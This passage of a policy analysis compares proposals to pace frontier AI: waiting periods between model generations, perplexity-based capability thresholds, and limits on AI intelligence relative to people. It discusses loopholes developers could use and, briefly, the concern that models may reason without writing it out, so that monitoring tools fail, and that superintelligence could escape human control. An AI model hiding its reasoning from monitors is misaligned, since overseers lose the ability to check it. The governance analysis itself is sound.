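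Anthropic exempts safety, security and compliance work from its wait, and Amodei wants the law to include similar narrow exemptions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Such a rule would have the largest effect if all work on the next model generation stopped during the wait. If a generation takes four months, adding two months would then make the cycle six months long and cut the pace by 33%, while adding three would make it seven months long and cut the pace by 43%. These figures ignore overhang. If chips and ideas built up during each wait with f = 0.73, and developers used them in the next generation, the cuts would shrink to about 9% and 12%.

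In practice the work wouldn't stop, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The effect then depends on how much better the new model is at research. The table, which leaves out overhang, compares the simple case with two invented ones, in which research goes 1.5 or 1.1 times as fast with the new model as with the old one.

| Wait | Cut in pace if all work stops | If the new model is 1.5 times as fast | If it is 1.1 times as fast |
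|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 60 days | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 90 days | 43% | 20% | 6% |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with a deployed model that is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

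Häggström reaches a similar view of the 14 days with simpler arithmetic. He assumes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI and that nothing else advances during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days. Häggström considers six generations optimistic, and his second assumption also favors Anthropic, so his figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's.

The wait should matter more as AI takes over more of the research, since a new model would then make a bigger difference to it. The wait could stop the fastest kind of feedback, in which each model starts improving the next on the day it is finished. That would help in a surge after a long pause, when several new models might arrive in quick succession.

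A developer would have several ways to comply without slowing down. It normally tests a new model for two to four weeks before using it widely, so a 14-day wait may add no delay. It could use an unfinished version of the model for research before declaring the training complete. It could split one large improvement across several models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also do alignment research that improves capabilities, such as work on better reinforcement learning environments.

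Anthropic enforces its own rule for now. Embedded evaluators could check it by reading records of which models its researchers used and for what work. The proposed law would need an agency to do the same at every frontier company and to decide which research is exempt. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, in its October filing, cautioned investors against reading too much into Amodei's essays and said the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

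### Shared thresholds based on perplexity

A compute ceiling doesn't account for better algorithms, and a waiting period doesn't account for what people do with older models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based on a measure of the model itself, its perplexity, which describes how well it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) gives the example of a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, which has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would score 1.

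The logarithm of this number is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

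He wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. After a pause, a series of such limits could control the release of stored algorithms as well as stored chips, at least for pretraining.

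Steps measured in perplexity are hard to space. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Pachocki expects small gains near that floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Equal steps would then allow bigger and bigger leaps, so the limits would have to get closer together as perplexity fell.

Kaplan pointed out that perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. A developer at the limit could therefore keep advancing through reinforcement learning. It could also deliberately worsen its score, for example by keeping code like OpenAI's out of pretraining and adding it later.

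Companies can compare scores if they use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Extending the arrangement to every rival would be harder, and a test set that many companies hold is easier to train on or avoid.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he named no one to verify the milestone. Companies might start by agreeing among themselves. Altman said in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that they don't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public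 more confidence. But agreeing not to build better products is a bigger step, and may well require both legislation and an exemption.

### A limit relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman included his thresholds in a broader proposal with two principles. The first is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the models. The second is that evolving limits should restrict how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

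The limit could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He expects monitoring and alignment to hold progress back first, and society to face the question of relative intelligence soon after.

Monitoring may get harder in the meantime. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said advanced models may do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning. A milestone based on today's monitoring tools could then be out of date by the time developers reach it.

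Altman and Brockman don't say how to compare a model's intelligence with a person's, and perplexity doesn't provide that comparison. They also don't say who would enforce the standards or what the penalty would be for breaking them, and they accept that applying the standards will take judgment. Whenever a developer wanted a higher limit, it could argue that its safeguards had improved or that people working with AI had become more capable.

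A limit that holds for years would also create an overhang. If it stopped larger training runs for three years while chips and algorithms kept improving, about 26 months of unused progress would build up, with f = 0.73. Keeping the speed multiple to 1.5 afterwards would require raising the limit gradually over at least four years. Whoever sets the limit would therefore have to plan the increases at the same time, or restrict chips and research as well.
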